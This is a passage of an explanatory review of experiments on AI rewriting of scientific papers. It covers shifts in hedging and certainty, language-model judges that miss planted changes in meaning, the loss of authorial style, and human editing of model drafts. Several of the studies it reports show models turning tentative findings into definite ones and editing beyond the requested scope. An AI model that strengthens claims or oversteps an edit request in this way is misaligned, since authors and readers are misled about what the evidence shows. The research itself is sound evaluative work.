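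AlignScore was more sensitive. Its lowest score, 0.895, was for the less confident versions. That score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed hedges and "boosters" (words such as "clearly" that add certainty) before comparing the texts.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also published rewrites of passages from their own paper, and some break Kaliutau's rule. They had written that a rewrite "should preserve the scientific content" of the original. In the confident version, a rewrite "preserves" that content, which turns a requirement into a result. Another rewrite changes the claim that papers "also differ" in content to the claim that they "invariably differ". The prompt had told the model to keep the scope and meaning of every claim.

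The model had also been told to sound more confident, which few authors would ask for openly. The native-style version is closer to what a second-language author wants. In that version, hedges rose slightly, from 1.5 to 2.3 per 1,000 words, and boosters fell from 1.9 to 1.7. The totals would not show whether a hedge was lost from one sentence and another added elsewhere. Even so, this is good evidence that a strong model with careful instructions can reword a whole paper without making it bolder overall.

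### How often a claim becomes more certain

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often AI paraphrasing changes the certainty of a scientific finding, the change that the nurse researcher has most reason to fear. They asked five models to paraphrase 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then compared each paraphrase with its source without being told which was which. It rated which text expressed the main finding with more certainty, on a five-point scale running from clearly one to clearly the other, with no clear difference in the middle. The researchers ran each comparison twice, reversing the order of the texts, and counted contradictory answers as a tie. They define certainty distortion as the share of pairs in which one text is rated more certain than the other.

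By this measure, 37.5% of GPT-5.4-nano's paraphrases and 64% of Llama 3.3's changed the certainty of the finding. The average across the five models was about half. The task did not require the models to shorten anything or write for a new audience.

Such a high figure raises the question of how reliable the model was as a judge. Belem and colleagues had 129 people rate 240 pairs of texts and compared each person's ratings with the average of the others'. The typical person's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with that average, and the model's had 0.47, so the model was a better guide to general opinion than one randomly chosen reader. But the people agreed with each other only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The figure also counts a verdict of "slightly more certain" the same as a clear one. About half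 of all paraphrases therefore contain a shift that some careful readers would notice, but others might dispute many of those shifts, so the figure does not show that half of all paraphrases misreport a finding.

When the models were asked only to paraphrase, a little over half of their changes to certainty raised it. According to the paper's abstract, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it, but that ratio averages over several tasks, including one in which the models rewrote the findings for *The New York Times*.

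The risk is higher for tentative findings. Across the two scientific tasks combined, four of the five models made between 50% and 75% of the least certain findings sound more certain, and weakened between 20% and 50% of the most certain ones. Some of this is unavoidable, because a very cautious sentence has little room to become more cautious. But the most certain findings likewise have little room to become more certain, and the effect there was smaller. Models are most likely to strengthen sentences like the one about 24 nurses, which contains "may suggest".

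The tendency to increase certainty was also stronger in longer texts. When the models paraphrased, simplified or summarised 500 whole abstracts, they changed the certainty of only 15% to 25% of the claims, but they made between 3 and 11 increases for every decrease. These figures are less reliable because the judge first had to match each claim to its counterpart in the new text, and the researchers have not yet properly checked this matching against human readers.

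The same paper has a medical example. A radiology report listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for a change in a patient's chest. The paraphrase by Qwen3, a small open model, gave the disease as the explanation. A doctor who saw only the paraphrase might start treating the disease.

The error is easy to overlook because every medical term in that paraphrase could be correct. Kaliutau cites a 2026 paper by Nnamdi and colleagues, who call such losses "epistemic erosion" and treat them as a separate class of error from hallucination, the invention of facts. According to Kaliutau, that paper found shifts in certainty in clinical, legal and scientific text.

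A single rate of distortion also combines errors that differ greatly in seriousness. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) presents a benchmark for clinical text that separates them. It first records whether a diagnosis appears in the new version, and then whether the model made an uncertain diagnosis definite, reduced the uncertainty, or increased it. This is more useful to an author, since changing "possible" to "probable" is usually less serious than deleting the word.

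Repeated rewriting sometimes changes the meaning further. In radiology, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of sentences on its first pass, and by the fifth pass 40% were more certain than the original. With the scientific findings, most of the change came on the first pass. Laban and colleagues' results on repeated edits make it sensible for an author to return to her own draft before each round of editing, but she still has to check the first round carefully.

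It is less clear why models do this. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a model's own stance on a finding and how it changed the wording. Random word choice isn't the cause either, because distortion rose by 9% to 20% when the software always picked the most probable next word. Most of the extra changes made claims stronger, so the most probable wording tends to be bolder. The researchers suggest that models may have absorbed the conventions of science journalism, or that later training favours decisive answers because people prefer them, but they did not test either idea.

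None of these experiments gave the same sentences to human copyeditors, so the results cannot show whether models do this job worse than people. In the nearest comparison, the same judge found a shift in certainty in 24% of journalists' reports on the findings and in 44% to 75% of the models' news versions. This comparison is rough because the journalists had other goals and more context. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedges have become 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts since chatbots arrived, but the trend cannot show who or what removed them.

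### Stricter instructions and stronger models

To get the model to keep the hedges, Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their paraphrasing prompt: preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and do not change the certainty of the original. Together these cut the average rate of distortion from 51% to 40%. The third instruction also roughly balanced increases and decreases in certainty. That removes the overall bias, which would matter to someone studying thousands of abstracts, but an individual author's most important claim could still be among the 40% that are distorted.

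Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026), in *Paper Pilot*, applied stricter rules to a request more likely to encourage exaggeration. Paper Pilot is a set of procedures for writing papers with a chatbot in which a human author must approve each stage. In a preliminary test, they gave two OpenAI models short, carefully hedged paragraphs with the data behind them and asked for a version that was "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". A revision counted as drifting if it added a number that the data did not support, added a promotional or comparative word such as "dramatically", or removed a hedge. A program scored the revisions by comparing them with the originals.

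All 45 revisions drifted under the plain request. When the prompt also told the model to stay within the evidence, 28 of 45 drifted. Jha and colleagues say this roughly halved the drift, although a fall from 100% to 62% is somewhat less than that. The number of lost hedges fell more steeply, from 151 to 40, and the promotional words disappeared.

This test is harsh, because losing one hedge is enough for a revision to fail, even though some hedges are redundant. It also used only three paragraphs, all invented for the test. Asking for "compelling" prose encourages exaggeration, though many researchers do ask for it. Under the plain request, the older GPT-4o-mini added 54 promotional words over 30 revisions, while GPT-5.2 added two over 15. But GPT-5.2 removed slightly more hedges per revision, about 3.7 against 3.2. Its exaggerations would be harder to spot, because an author is more likely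 to notice an added word like "dramatically" than a missing "may".

Belem and colleagues also found that larger models did not solve the problem. To save money, they tested the larger models only on news rewriting and radiology paraphrases. In news rewriting, Claude's rate of distortion fell from 75% for Haiku 4.5 to 56% for Opus 4.7, and Gemini's fell from 75% to 70%. The largest GPT model did no better overall than the smallest, at 46% against 44%, although it raised certainty less often. On radiology paraphrases, Opus 4.7 was barely better than Haiku, at 27% against 29%, and the middle-sized GPT model beat the largest. Larger models might still do clearly better at paraphrasing scientific findings, which the researchers did not test them on.

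Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment with Claude Opus 5 is the closest thing to a test of a recent, powerful model on real manuscripts. Its results look far better than Belem and colleagues', but the two studies used different models, prompts and measures. Much of the difference in results is probably because Belem and colleagues' models were given a single sentence to paraphrase and could hardly return it unchanged, whereas Opus 5 could keep a sentence, and therefore its meaning, exactly as it was, and often did. This gives authors a reason to ask for changes only where the English needs them.

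There seems to be no published experiment in which specialists compare full manuscripts, claim by claim, with paraphrases by one of the strongest current models. Such a study would be slow and expensive, but it would answer the nurse researcher's question much more directly than any similarity score.

### Whether a second model notices the change

Kaliutau tested how well models catch changes in meaning when they compare an original text with its edited version. An author with several hundred new sentences to check might be tempted to use another chatbot this way. Kaliutau planted every change, so the experiment cannot show how often editing changes the meaning.

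The 80 passages came from a public dataset for a competition to guess which language model wrote a text, so models had written the source passages too. Kaliutau made one change in each. Forty changes altered possibility or necessity ("may" to "will"), 29 altered frequency or quantity ("some streams" to "all streams"), and 11 altered precision ("roughly" to "exactly").

Four models then judged whether each altered passage preserved the meaning of the source. In the first condition, the planted change was the only difference. In the second, Gemma 4 31B, one of the four judges, had reworded the rest of the passage but kept the altered sentence word for word. The third used the same rewrites but gave the judges a checklist covering factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and causation. The judges should have rejected every altered passage. The table shows how many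 each model approved. The totals are below 80 where a model failed to return a usable answer.

| Judge | Planted change alone | Change inside a wider rewrite | Same rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 (0%) | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
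| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 (0%) |

Every judge did worse when the surrounding prose had changed. Among passages with a usable answer in both conditions, false approvals rose by 23 to 60 percentage points, and no judge caught a change in the rewrite that it had missed in the simpler version. The judges were fairly small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. Still, the results are a problem for anyone who wants a paraphrase checked, because the judges were less reliable on rewritten text.

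The judges sometimes detected the change. In one source passage, people "often" mistake familiarity for understanding, and the altered version replaced "often" with "always". DeepSeek rejected this change when it was the only difference. It approved a wider rewrite containing the same change, although its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected that rewrite because of the word "always".

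A scientific author needs a strict standard for preserved meaning, and would have taken DeepSeek's approval as permission to stop checking. The approval could be defended by a looser standard, since the basic prompt asked only whether the passage preserved the meaning, and in ordinary conversation a paraphrase that swaps "always" for "often" might pass. The judges may have applied that looser standard to freer rewrites, as a person might. Errors of this kind can also be repeated in later accounts of the research. Kaliutau cites a study of health news in which 81% of stories overstated a causal claim when the university's press release had done so, against 18% when it had not.

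Some of Kaliutau's other results need caution. A blind review of 24 of the wider rewrites found another possible change of meaning in 20 of them, although the model that wrote them was told to keep every qualification. This makes the approvals look worse, since many of the approved passages probably had more than one fault. It is also limited, accidental evidence that rewriting changes meaning. In one passage, though, the rewrite had added an exception after "always" that made it unclear whether the planted change was still an error.

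A more serious gap is that the checklist was never tested on a full paraphrase that was faithful. To see whether the judges would accept harmless changes, Kaliutau gave them source passages with only a heading added, and they accepted nearly all of these. A checklist that made a model reject every paraphrase would have scored just as well in the table, but an author who got a warning about every paragraph would soon stop reading the warnings. Kaliutau lists this as a question for future work.

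Kaliutau's audit does not directly undermine Macharla Vasu and colleagues' near-perfect scores for preserved content, since it tested language models as judges and they used embeddings, word comparisons and AlignScore. But all of these methods give one result for a stretch of text in which a single word may have changed the claim, and the ninefold rise in hedges showed how little such a change can affect the score. The scores are good evidence that the topics, terminology and most of the facts survived, but weak evidence that each claim kept its strength.

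In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' main result, AI reviewers gave the higher score to the confident version of a paper 1.3 to 7 times as often as to the less confident one. They conclude that the reviewers reward confident style regardless of content. But if some of the confident versions also made stronger claims, the reviewers may have been partly rewarding those claims.

The same objection applies less to Belem and colleagues' results, even though their judge was also a language model. They asked it only about certainty and had it give its reasons first, which is closer to Kaliutau's checklist than to a general question about meaning. They also compared its judgments with people's. If it still missed some changes, as Kaliutau's judges did, the true rate of distortion would be higher than reported.

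Kaliutau recommends keeping the original wording next to the edited sentence wherever the strength of a claim matters. The nurse researcher could first mark every hedge, number and limit on scope in her draft, such as "somewhat", "may suggest" and "in our sample of 24 nurses", then check what happened to each one in the new version.

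## Experiments on whether rewriting keeps the author's style

Even if the nurse researcher checks the paraphrase and finds that every hedge, number and limit on scope has survived, the paper may still not sound like her. A writer's voice is the set of habits in wording and structure that lets readers recognise the writer's texts, and a rewrite could remove those habits without changing any claim.

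Most experimenters test whether rewriting keeps an author's style by using a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort texts by author. They have a model rewrite some of the texts and check whether the classifier still sorts them correctly. To score the results, someone has to decide who counts as the author of a rewritten text.

### The Ship of Theseus as an experiment

Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) built an experiment around this difficulty in *A Ship of Theseus*. The title refers to the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every plank. If a ship is its design and purpose, it is the same ship. If a ship is its timber, anyone who saved the old planks could rebuild the real one. A third answer is that the ship keeps its history but has become a different physical object.

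Tripto and colleagues compared each paraphrase to replacing planks in the Ship of Theseus. They noticed that other researchers had made opposite assumptions about who counts as the author after paraphrasing. Those who paraphrased texts to try to fool a classifier still counted the original writer as the author, so they treated a different attribution as the classifier's mistake. Those who had language models rewrite human texts to build collections of AI writing counted the model as the author.

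The experiment used seven kinds of text: news stories, technology newsletters, abstracts of scientific articles, short stories, Yelp reviews, and arguments and explanations from Reddit. Six language models each continued every human text from its first 30 words, making seven sources in all. Four programs then each paraphrased the texts three times in succession, each time starting from its own previous version. Two were general language models (ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2), and two were built for paraphrasing (Dipper and Pegasus).

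The best classifier had to assign each text to one of the seven sources, and Tripto and colleagues scored it by F1, which combines two kinds of success. Precision (P) is the share of the texts credited to a source that really came from it, and recall (R) is the share of that source's texts that the classifier found. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a source produced 80 texts and a classifier attributes 50 texts to it, 40 of them correctly, precision is 0.8 (40/50), recall is 0.5 (40/80) and F1 is about 0.62. A perfect F1 is 1, and random guessing among seven sources of equal size would average about 0.14.

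Before any paraphrasing, the classifier's average F1 was 0.77. When the original writer was counted as the correct author, one ChatGPT paraphrase lowered the score to 0.33, and two more passes lowered it only to 0.29. The first paraphrase lowered the score by just 6.9%, to about 0.72, when ChatGPT was counted as the correct author instead. Most of the apparent failure therefore came from the choice of which author to count as correct, since ChatGPT had left enough of its own style on the texts for the classifier to attribute many of them to ChatGPT.

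Scientific abstracts kept their writers' style somewhat better. After one ChatGPT paraphrase, they scored 0.43 when the original writer was counted as the author and 0.69 when ChatGPT was. News stories scored 0.26 with the original writer counted as the author. Tripto and colleagues suggest that formal writing has a more consistent style across sources, so a paraphrase has less to change.

They conclude that who counts as the author of a paraphrased text depends on why the question is being asked. In a scientific article the ideas matter most, so a paraphrase should leave authorship with the scientist. For someone trying to detect AI text, style matters most, and heavy paraphrasing should make the model the author. In fiction both matter, and writers should keep much of their own wording.

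This works well for the byline, since few people would take the nurse researcher's name off her study because ChatGPT reworded it. But a journal may want to know both who is responsible for the paper and whether a model worded it. If "authorship" covers both questions, she can be both the author and not the author of the same page. It would be clearer to say that she is the author and that a model worded the text.

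The detection results only partly support the conclusion. For Reddit explanations, a trained detector scored 0.88 when ChatGPT counted as the author of its paraphrases and 0.51 when the original writer did. For news stories the order was reversed, with scores of 0.60 and 0.83. Scientific prose is probably closer to news than to Reddit, so even for detection alone, we can't assume that a paraphrase belongs to the model.

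The argument about science also has a gap. It leaves authorship with the scientist because the paraphrase keeps her ideas, but the experiments on certainty showed that paraphrases often alter those ideas slightly. If authorship depends on content, a sentence that expresses more confidence than she had is not yet hers.

### Telling one writer from another

Tripto and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about individual voice, because it treated all the human writers as a single "author". The classifier learned to distinguish people from language models rather than to distinguish one person from another.

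Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested whether individual writers could still be identified after a model rewrote their text. They trained a style-sensitive classifier on the earlier writing of 50 bloggers. It identified the right blogger for 81.5% of new posts, but only 15% after a model rewrote the posts for clarity and professionalism. For emails by 20 people at the energy company Enron, accuracy fell from 71% to 19%. Most of the tests used a very small model for the rewriting, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash reduced accuracy nearly as much.

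Correcting only grammar and spelling reduced the classifier's accuracy far less. On the blogs, a conventional grammar corrector lowered it by 15 percentage points, compared with 66.5 for the full rewrite. Having more text to analyse did not make rewritten posts reliably identifiable, which matters for papers because they are much longer than blog posts. When Malik and Awan pooled several posts by each of 20 bloggers, eight original posts per blogger were enough to identify all of them, while accuracy on rewritten posts levelled off at around half.

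With newspaper writing, by contrast, the classifier picked the right writer out of 25 Reuters journalists 71% of the time before rewriting and 70% after it. Each journalist covered a particular beat, so the topic was enough to identify the writer. A test based on function words (small words such as "the" and "of") did much worse after the rewrite, which shows that the journalists' style had changed.

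Scientists also tend to keep to particular topics. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022) trained a program to identify who wrote anonymous manuscripts from the text and the names in the bibliography. It got up to 73% of them right in collections with as many as 2,000 authors. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that a language model's guesses about authors seemed to depend mainly on the research focus and how the problem was framed, more than on style. The nurse researcher's colleagues might therefore recognise her paper after a full paraphrase because few other people study sleep and memory in nurses, which would not be evidence that her voice had survived.

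### Asking the model to keep the voice

When Malik and Awan told the model to preserve the author's voice, rewriting still removed most of the signal their style-sensitive classifier relied on. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, tested the same approach on three much stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The texts were 300 personal narratives, including Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of spoken stories. Each model rewrote every story three times, with instructions to improve it while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone", or just to rewrite it. Van Nuenen compared the 2,700 rewrites with the originals on 13 features of style, such as word length, contractions and commas.

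When asked only to improve the stories, all three models shifted each of the 13 features in the same direction. The rewritten stories had fewer function words, contractions and first-person pronouns. The models in Abdulhai and colleagues' essay study also cut pronouns. The rewritten stories also had longer words, a more varied vocabulary and 67% more commas, and the share containing a dash rose from 26% to 72%.

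Van Nuenen measured the size of each change with Cohen's d, the average change divided by a measure of how much the texts, or the changes to them, vary. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. The average was 1.11 for "improve" and 1.16 for "rewrite", so asking for improvement did not cause the changes. Asking the models to keep the author's voice lowered the average by about a third, to 0.76. Most features still changed in the same direction, but by less. The two exceptions were in GPT's and Claude's rewrites, where contractions became slightly more common instead of rarer and sentences became shorter instead of longer.

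Telling the models to respect the author's voice limited what they added more than what they removed. It roughly halved the increases in emotional vocabulary and word length, but it reduced the loss of function words and first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%. An author who gives this instruction may therefore get a less embellished text that still has fewer of her usual function words and first-person pronouns.

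Asking Claude to preserve the author's voice sometimes had the opposite effect. One narrator described messaging a stranger online who had changed their name to "disgusting trash". Claude's voice-preserving version added "Something inside me shifted" and turned a plain account into a literary one. Claude's rewrites also varied less from one another when it was told to preserve voice. Van Nuenen suggests that a model may respond to the word "voice" by adding more of it.

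These are not scientific texts, so the figures don't carry over directly. A journal article has few contractions to lose, and the more formal stories in the collection generally changed less. The rewrites also used fewer causal connectives, such as "because" and "therefore", and the voice instruction hardly helped. This makes a story's narration more distant. The effect is worth testing on papers, because in a discussion section it could remove the stated link between a result and its explanation.

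### Polished abstracts

The largest set of experiments on scientific prose is in Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Large language models reshape the language of science*. They took abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT, so that the originals were unlikely to have been written or edited by a chatbot. Three samples of 1,000 came from papers whose authors all had Chinese names and worked at Chinese institutions, and another three came from authors with English names at American or British institutions. Language models polished the abstracts, and Lin and colleagues compared the versions on seven measures of vocabulary and 14 of sentence structure.

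The polished abstracts had richer vocabulary, with longer words and a higher proportion of content words, but simpler sentence structures. This pattern held for ChatGPT, DeepSeek, LLaMA and Qianwen, for four versions of ChatGPT and for three prompts. It also held for both native speakers and people who had learned English as a second language, so polishing did more than correct the second group's English.

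The two groups still wrote differently after polishing. The changes it made were far smaller than the original differences between the groups. Lin and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to language background and writing habits. But the papers they sampled from also included more social science and humanities on the American and British side. In the same study, social scientists' abstracts had the most complex syntax and the simplest vocabulary of any domain, so some of the remaining difference may be due to field.

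Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, avoided much of this problem by testing abstracts from a single field, computational linguistics. They trained classifiers to identify the authors' native language from eight options, counting American and British English separately. One classifier had an F1 of 0.73 on abstracts from 2015 or earlier. Its F1 fell to 0.46 after GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts, with prompts ranging from light proofreading to a full improvement in fluency, and to 0.37 after Google's Gemma 3 rewrote them.

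The classifier correctly identified 56% of abstracts by British writers before GPT-4o rewrote them and 11% afterwards. It also labelled more texts as American after the rewrite. The native-language labels were estimated from names and affiliations, and each language had only 50 papers per period, so the figures for any one language are rough.

These results can be reconciled with Lin and colleagues', because two groups can keep different average sentence lengths while rewriting weakens many smaller traces that a classifier can use. Even the lowest score was well above the roughly 0.13 expected from guessing among eight languages. The classifiers were trained on ordinary published abstracts, and one trained on rewritten text might find traces that these missed. Malik and Awan's study of bloggers has the same limitation, although it matters less if the question is whether readers who know someone's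 earlier prose would recognise the rewritten version.

Experiments have produced partly conflicting results on how polishing changes sentences. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from computational linguistics papers, using prompts that colleagues and students said they used themselves. Like Lin and colleagues, they found longer words, but the vocabulary was less varied and the syntax more complex, with more adverbial clauses. The model's age probably doesn't explain the difference, since Lin and colleagues got their usual pattern from ChatGPT 3.5. Other possible reasons are that the passages came mostly from introductions, which leave more room for elaborate sentences than abstracts do, and that the two teams measured syntax differently.

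Text edited by a model also does not simply take on the style of text that a model wrote from scratch. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared the two across five kinds of writing, including scientific abstracts. Editing mainly changed lexical density, the share of words that carry content, which mattered little in telling generated text from human writing. Tripto and colleagues' account of the model imposing its style on a text therefore seems to fit full paraphrasing better than the whole range of editing requests.

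### Does a scientific paper need a voice?

Many scientists would not care whether rewriting keeps their style. They are trained to keep themselves out of the text, journals impose a standard order of sections, and copyeditors remove the remaining quirks. A paper with nine authors has no single voice to protect. A physicist looking up a measurement wants the number and its uncertainty, and gains nothing from the writer's personality in the methods section.

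Rewriting also removes some traits that the author never chose. A Japanese researcher who leaves out "a" and "the" is not doing so to express herself, and she may be glad to lose a habit that draws complaints from reviewers.

The limited evidence from readers supports the same conclusion. Miletić and Falk asked 20 researchers in computational linguistics to compare original passages with GPT-3.5's improved versions, without labels. Two people judged each of the 200 pairs. The readers tended to find the improved versions clearer, more exciting and slightly more authentic, but there was no reliable difference in trustworthiness. In interviews afterwards, five of the readers made mostly negative comments about AI writing, in contrast to the group's ratings.

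That result is evidence against the view that polishing spoils scientific prose. However, readers may like a smooth paragraph the first time and tire of it after meeting the same rhythm in many papers. The experiment could not detect this because readers saw only one short pair of passages at a time. A 2026 paper on the spread of antithesis in computational linguistics is titled *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, which suggests that some readers do feel this annoyance, though one title is not evidence about readers in general.

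Comas-Forgas and colleagues, whose warning appears in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), argue that AI is pushing academic language towards a polished, generic register and eroding individual styles. The publisher APS Press bans stylistic changes made by AI.

The best reason to preserve a scientist's style is that some habits of wording are also habits of judgement. One researcher writes "shows" only after a replication, while another writes it after any significant result. Colleagues who have read both for years can learn to allow for the difference. If the same model rewords both researchers' papers, "shows" may reflect the model's habit, and readers lose a clue about how far to trust the claim. This could happen even if each paraphrase were defensible on its own, because the clue comes from comparing one writer's papers with another's.

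A clumsy paragraph sometimes marks a place where the author had not worked out what the data meant, and an experienced referee knows to question it. A model can make that paragraph as fluent as the rest without improving the reasoning. It is unclear how much readers rely on such clues. Readers new to a field can't use them at all, and many papers come from authors whose work the reader has never read.

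For readers outside the field, the more likely problem is dense text. Lin and colleagues worry that combining longer words with simpler sentences will suit specialists but remove some of the connecting structure that helps outsiders follow an argument. They did not test comprehension, and Miletić and Falk's readers, who found the polished text clearer, were all experts in the subject.

The loss also depends on the part of the paper. A reader would hardly miss the nurse researcher's voice in the description of her memory test. In the discussion, where she decides how much 24 nurses can show about sleep, readers can judge how doubtful she is partly from the way she usually phrases doubt. An author who wants help with her English could let the model reword the methods freely and ask it only for corrections in the discussion.

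## Experiments with people who write and edit with AI

In most of the experiments on meaning and style, nobody read the model's output before the researchers scored it, so nobody could restore a lost hedge. The nurse researcher would read her paraphrase before submitting it, and ICMJE's requirement of final approval relies on that reading. Whether approval is a real decision depends on how people behave when they read fluent text.

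### Free use of a chatbot

Besides having models revise old student essays, Abdulhai and colleagues ran an experiment with 100 native English speakers in the US, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked each person to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a language model and 55 to a group that could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked.

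Abdulhai and colleagues classed 28 of the 55 people as light users, who said the model had generated less than 40% of their text and whose chat logs supported this. Light users might ask it for information or for comments on their writing, and 12 people refused to let it generate any of the essay. The other 27 were heavy users.

Heavy AI users rated their essays as less creative, and much less in their own voice, than the control group rated theirs. But the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays and reported struggling about equally with the writing. The similar level of struggle is surprising, since AI wrote a large part of the heavy users' essays.

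Heavy users were less likely to take a side in their essays. A language model classified each essay as yes, no or neutral, and the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This increase is relative, so if 30% of the control group had written neutral essays, about 51% of the heavy users would have.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that essays generated by a model fail to convey what the model's users think. The experiment can't quite support this, because participants were randomly given access to the model but chose how heavily to rely on it. Someone with no firm opinion about money has more reason to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Self-selection may also explain the puzzle about struggling. If people who find writing hard turned to the model more often, its help could have brought them back to the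 average. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid the problem but dilute any effect, since half of the 55 made little use of the model.

Light users' essays resembled the control group's, both in content and in how the writers rated them. Abdulhai and colleagues take this as evidence that people can consult a model without distorting their writing. That is plausible, but light users by definition wrote most of their own sentences, so their essays were likely to resemble the control group's anyway.

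Heavy users were satisfied with the essay even though they could tell it didn't sound like them. An author who revises a paraphrase until she is satisfied may likewise stop while it still sounds like someone else.

### Editing abstracts for a bonus

People have little reason to be careful when writing an essay about happiness for a research website. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave them more reason by using scientific text and paying participants based on their results. The researchers took 45 computer science papers from leading conferences and had GPT-4o write a new abstract for each, based on passages from the paper. They asked 297 people, mostly students, to prepare abstracts for an imaginary conference.

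Each person edited three abstracts, with the relevant passages from the papers alongside. Some people received the published abstracts and others received abstracts written by GPT-4o. Within each group, about half learned where their abstracts came from. Everyone earned $15, plus another $15 if reviewers accepted a randomly chosen one of their three abstracts. The editing page recorded every keystroke and blocked copying so that people couldn't easily use a chatbot.

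Three reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published one. They came from a pool of 159, mostly graduate students, and didn't know whether the editor had started from a human text or from GPT-4o's. In the table, the amount of editing is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the starting text into the edited one. An abstract counted as accepted if at least two reviewers approved it.

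| Starting abstract | Did the editor know the source? | Average characters changed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

Editors who didn't know which abstracts GPT-4o had written changed those abstracts less than the human ones. They also rated GPT-4o's abstracts as more readable, at 73 out of 100 on average against 68, and were more confident in their edits when an abstract seemed more readable. This is worrying for anyone who has to approve a paraphrase, because a readable sentence can still be wrong. Editors with doctorates, however, changed GPT-4o's abstracts more than the human ones. They are the participants most like researchers who write real papers, but making more changes doesn't show that they made the right ones.

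Editors who knew the source made fewer changes to both kinds of abstract, but only the drop for human abstracts was statistically reliable. Hazra and colleagues suggest that people hold back when they know an expert wrote the text. They also conclude that people edited AI abstracts more extensively when they knew the source, but in their data the average fell from 245 characters to 211. The experiment offers little support for the hope that people will edit a text more heavily if they know a machine wrote it.

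Acceptance rates didn't differ reliably between the groups. GPT-4o's abstracts were about as acceptable as the published ones after fairly light editing (245 characters is less than a fifth of a 200-word abstract). Hazra and colleagues also found that abstracts with more edits did better. The scoring may have contributed to this, at least for the human abstracts, because it rewarded change. Reviewers moved a slider from 0 to 100, where 50 meant that the two versions were equally good, and only a score above 50 counted as a vote to accept. If an editor found nothing wrong with a published abstract and left it alone, reviewers would have seen two identical texts, and rating them as equal would have counted as a rejection.

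Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, re-examined the keystroke records from the same experiment, so their findings about people describe the same editors in more detail. They scored the abstracts before and after editing on five qualities that a program can compute from grammar and vocabulary. Agency, for example, is high when the text makes clear who does what. Coherence is high when neighbouring sentences stay on related topics and new information comes late in the sentence.

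Before editing, GPT-4o's abstracts were ahead on agency and sentence structure and behind on coherence. The same was true after editing, even though the editors had typed or deleted hundreds of characters in a typical session. Among editors with at least a master's degree, those who knew that GPT-4o had written an abstract restructured it much less and replaced individual words or phrases much more. Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI text. Another explanation could be that people look for suspicious words when they know a model wrote something. Either way, an editor who concentrates on single words could miss that a paragraph's argument relies too heavily on one result if every word in it is defensible.

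Da Silva and colleagues also had two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, revise all 90 starting abstracts. For each quality, they split the abstracts into those that had scored below the median and those that had scored above it. The weaker half rose from about the 27th percentile to the 47th on average. In the stronger half, coherence fell by about 14 points.

They sum this up by saying that model editors make bad abstracts average and good ones worse. That is a little harsh, because the stronger half also improved slightly on economy (how efficiently a text conveys its information), and the other three qualities showed no reliable change. Some of the pattern would probably appear with any editor. If an abstract scores unusually well on coherence, its sentences are already unusually well arranged, and most rearrangements will make it worse. The human editors also tended to lower the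 scores of the strongest passages. None of these scores measures whether the claims are still true after editing.

Where the models made their edits matters more to an author who has to approve them. Da Silva and colleagues picked 200 places where a person had revised a word, a phrase or a longer stretch, and asked the models to improve the same text. The models often changed text well beyond it. Explicitly telling them to stay within the same scope helped, but they still made sentence-level changes significantly more often than the people had. An author who asks about one phrase will check that phrase but may not look at the next sentence.

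### Making a model's draft sound like its editor

The abstracts belonged to strangers, so the experiment couldn't show whether people can put their own voice back into a text. Baumler, Bao and colleagues tested this in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026). Their 81 participants worked on tasks for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows, apology letters and eulogies. For some tasks, participants listed a few details, received a draft from one of OpenAI's models and edited it into their own style. For others, they wrote without help, which gave the researchers samples of each person's usual writing.

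A program trained to recognise authors then measured how similar the texts were in style. Editing moved the drafts somewhat closer to the participant's own writing, and more so than to other people's, so participants were adding something personal and not only making the text sound human. One changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and others switched to British spelling or added religious language to a eulogy.

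But the edited texts remained much closer to the model's style than to their editors' own. A participant's edited text was also more like other participants' edited texts than like what the same person had written alone.

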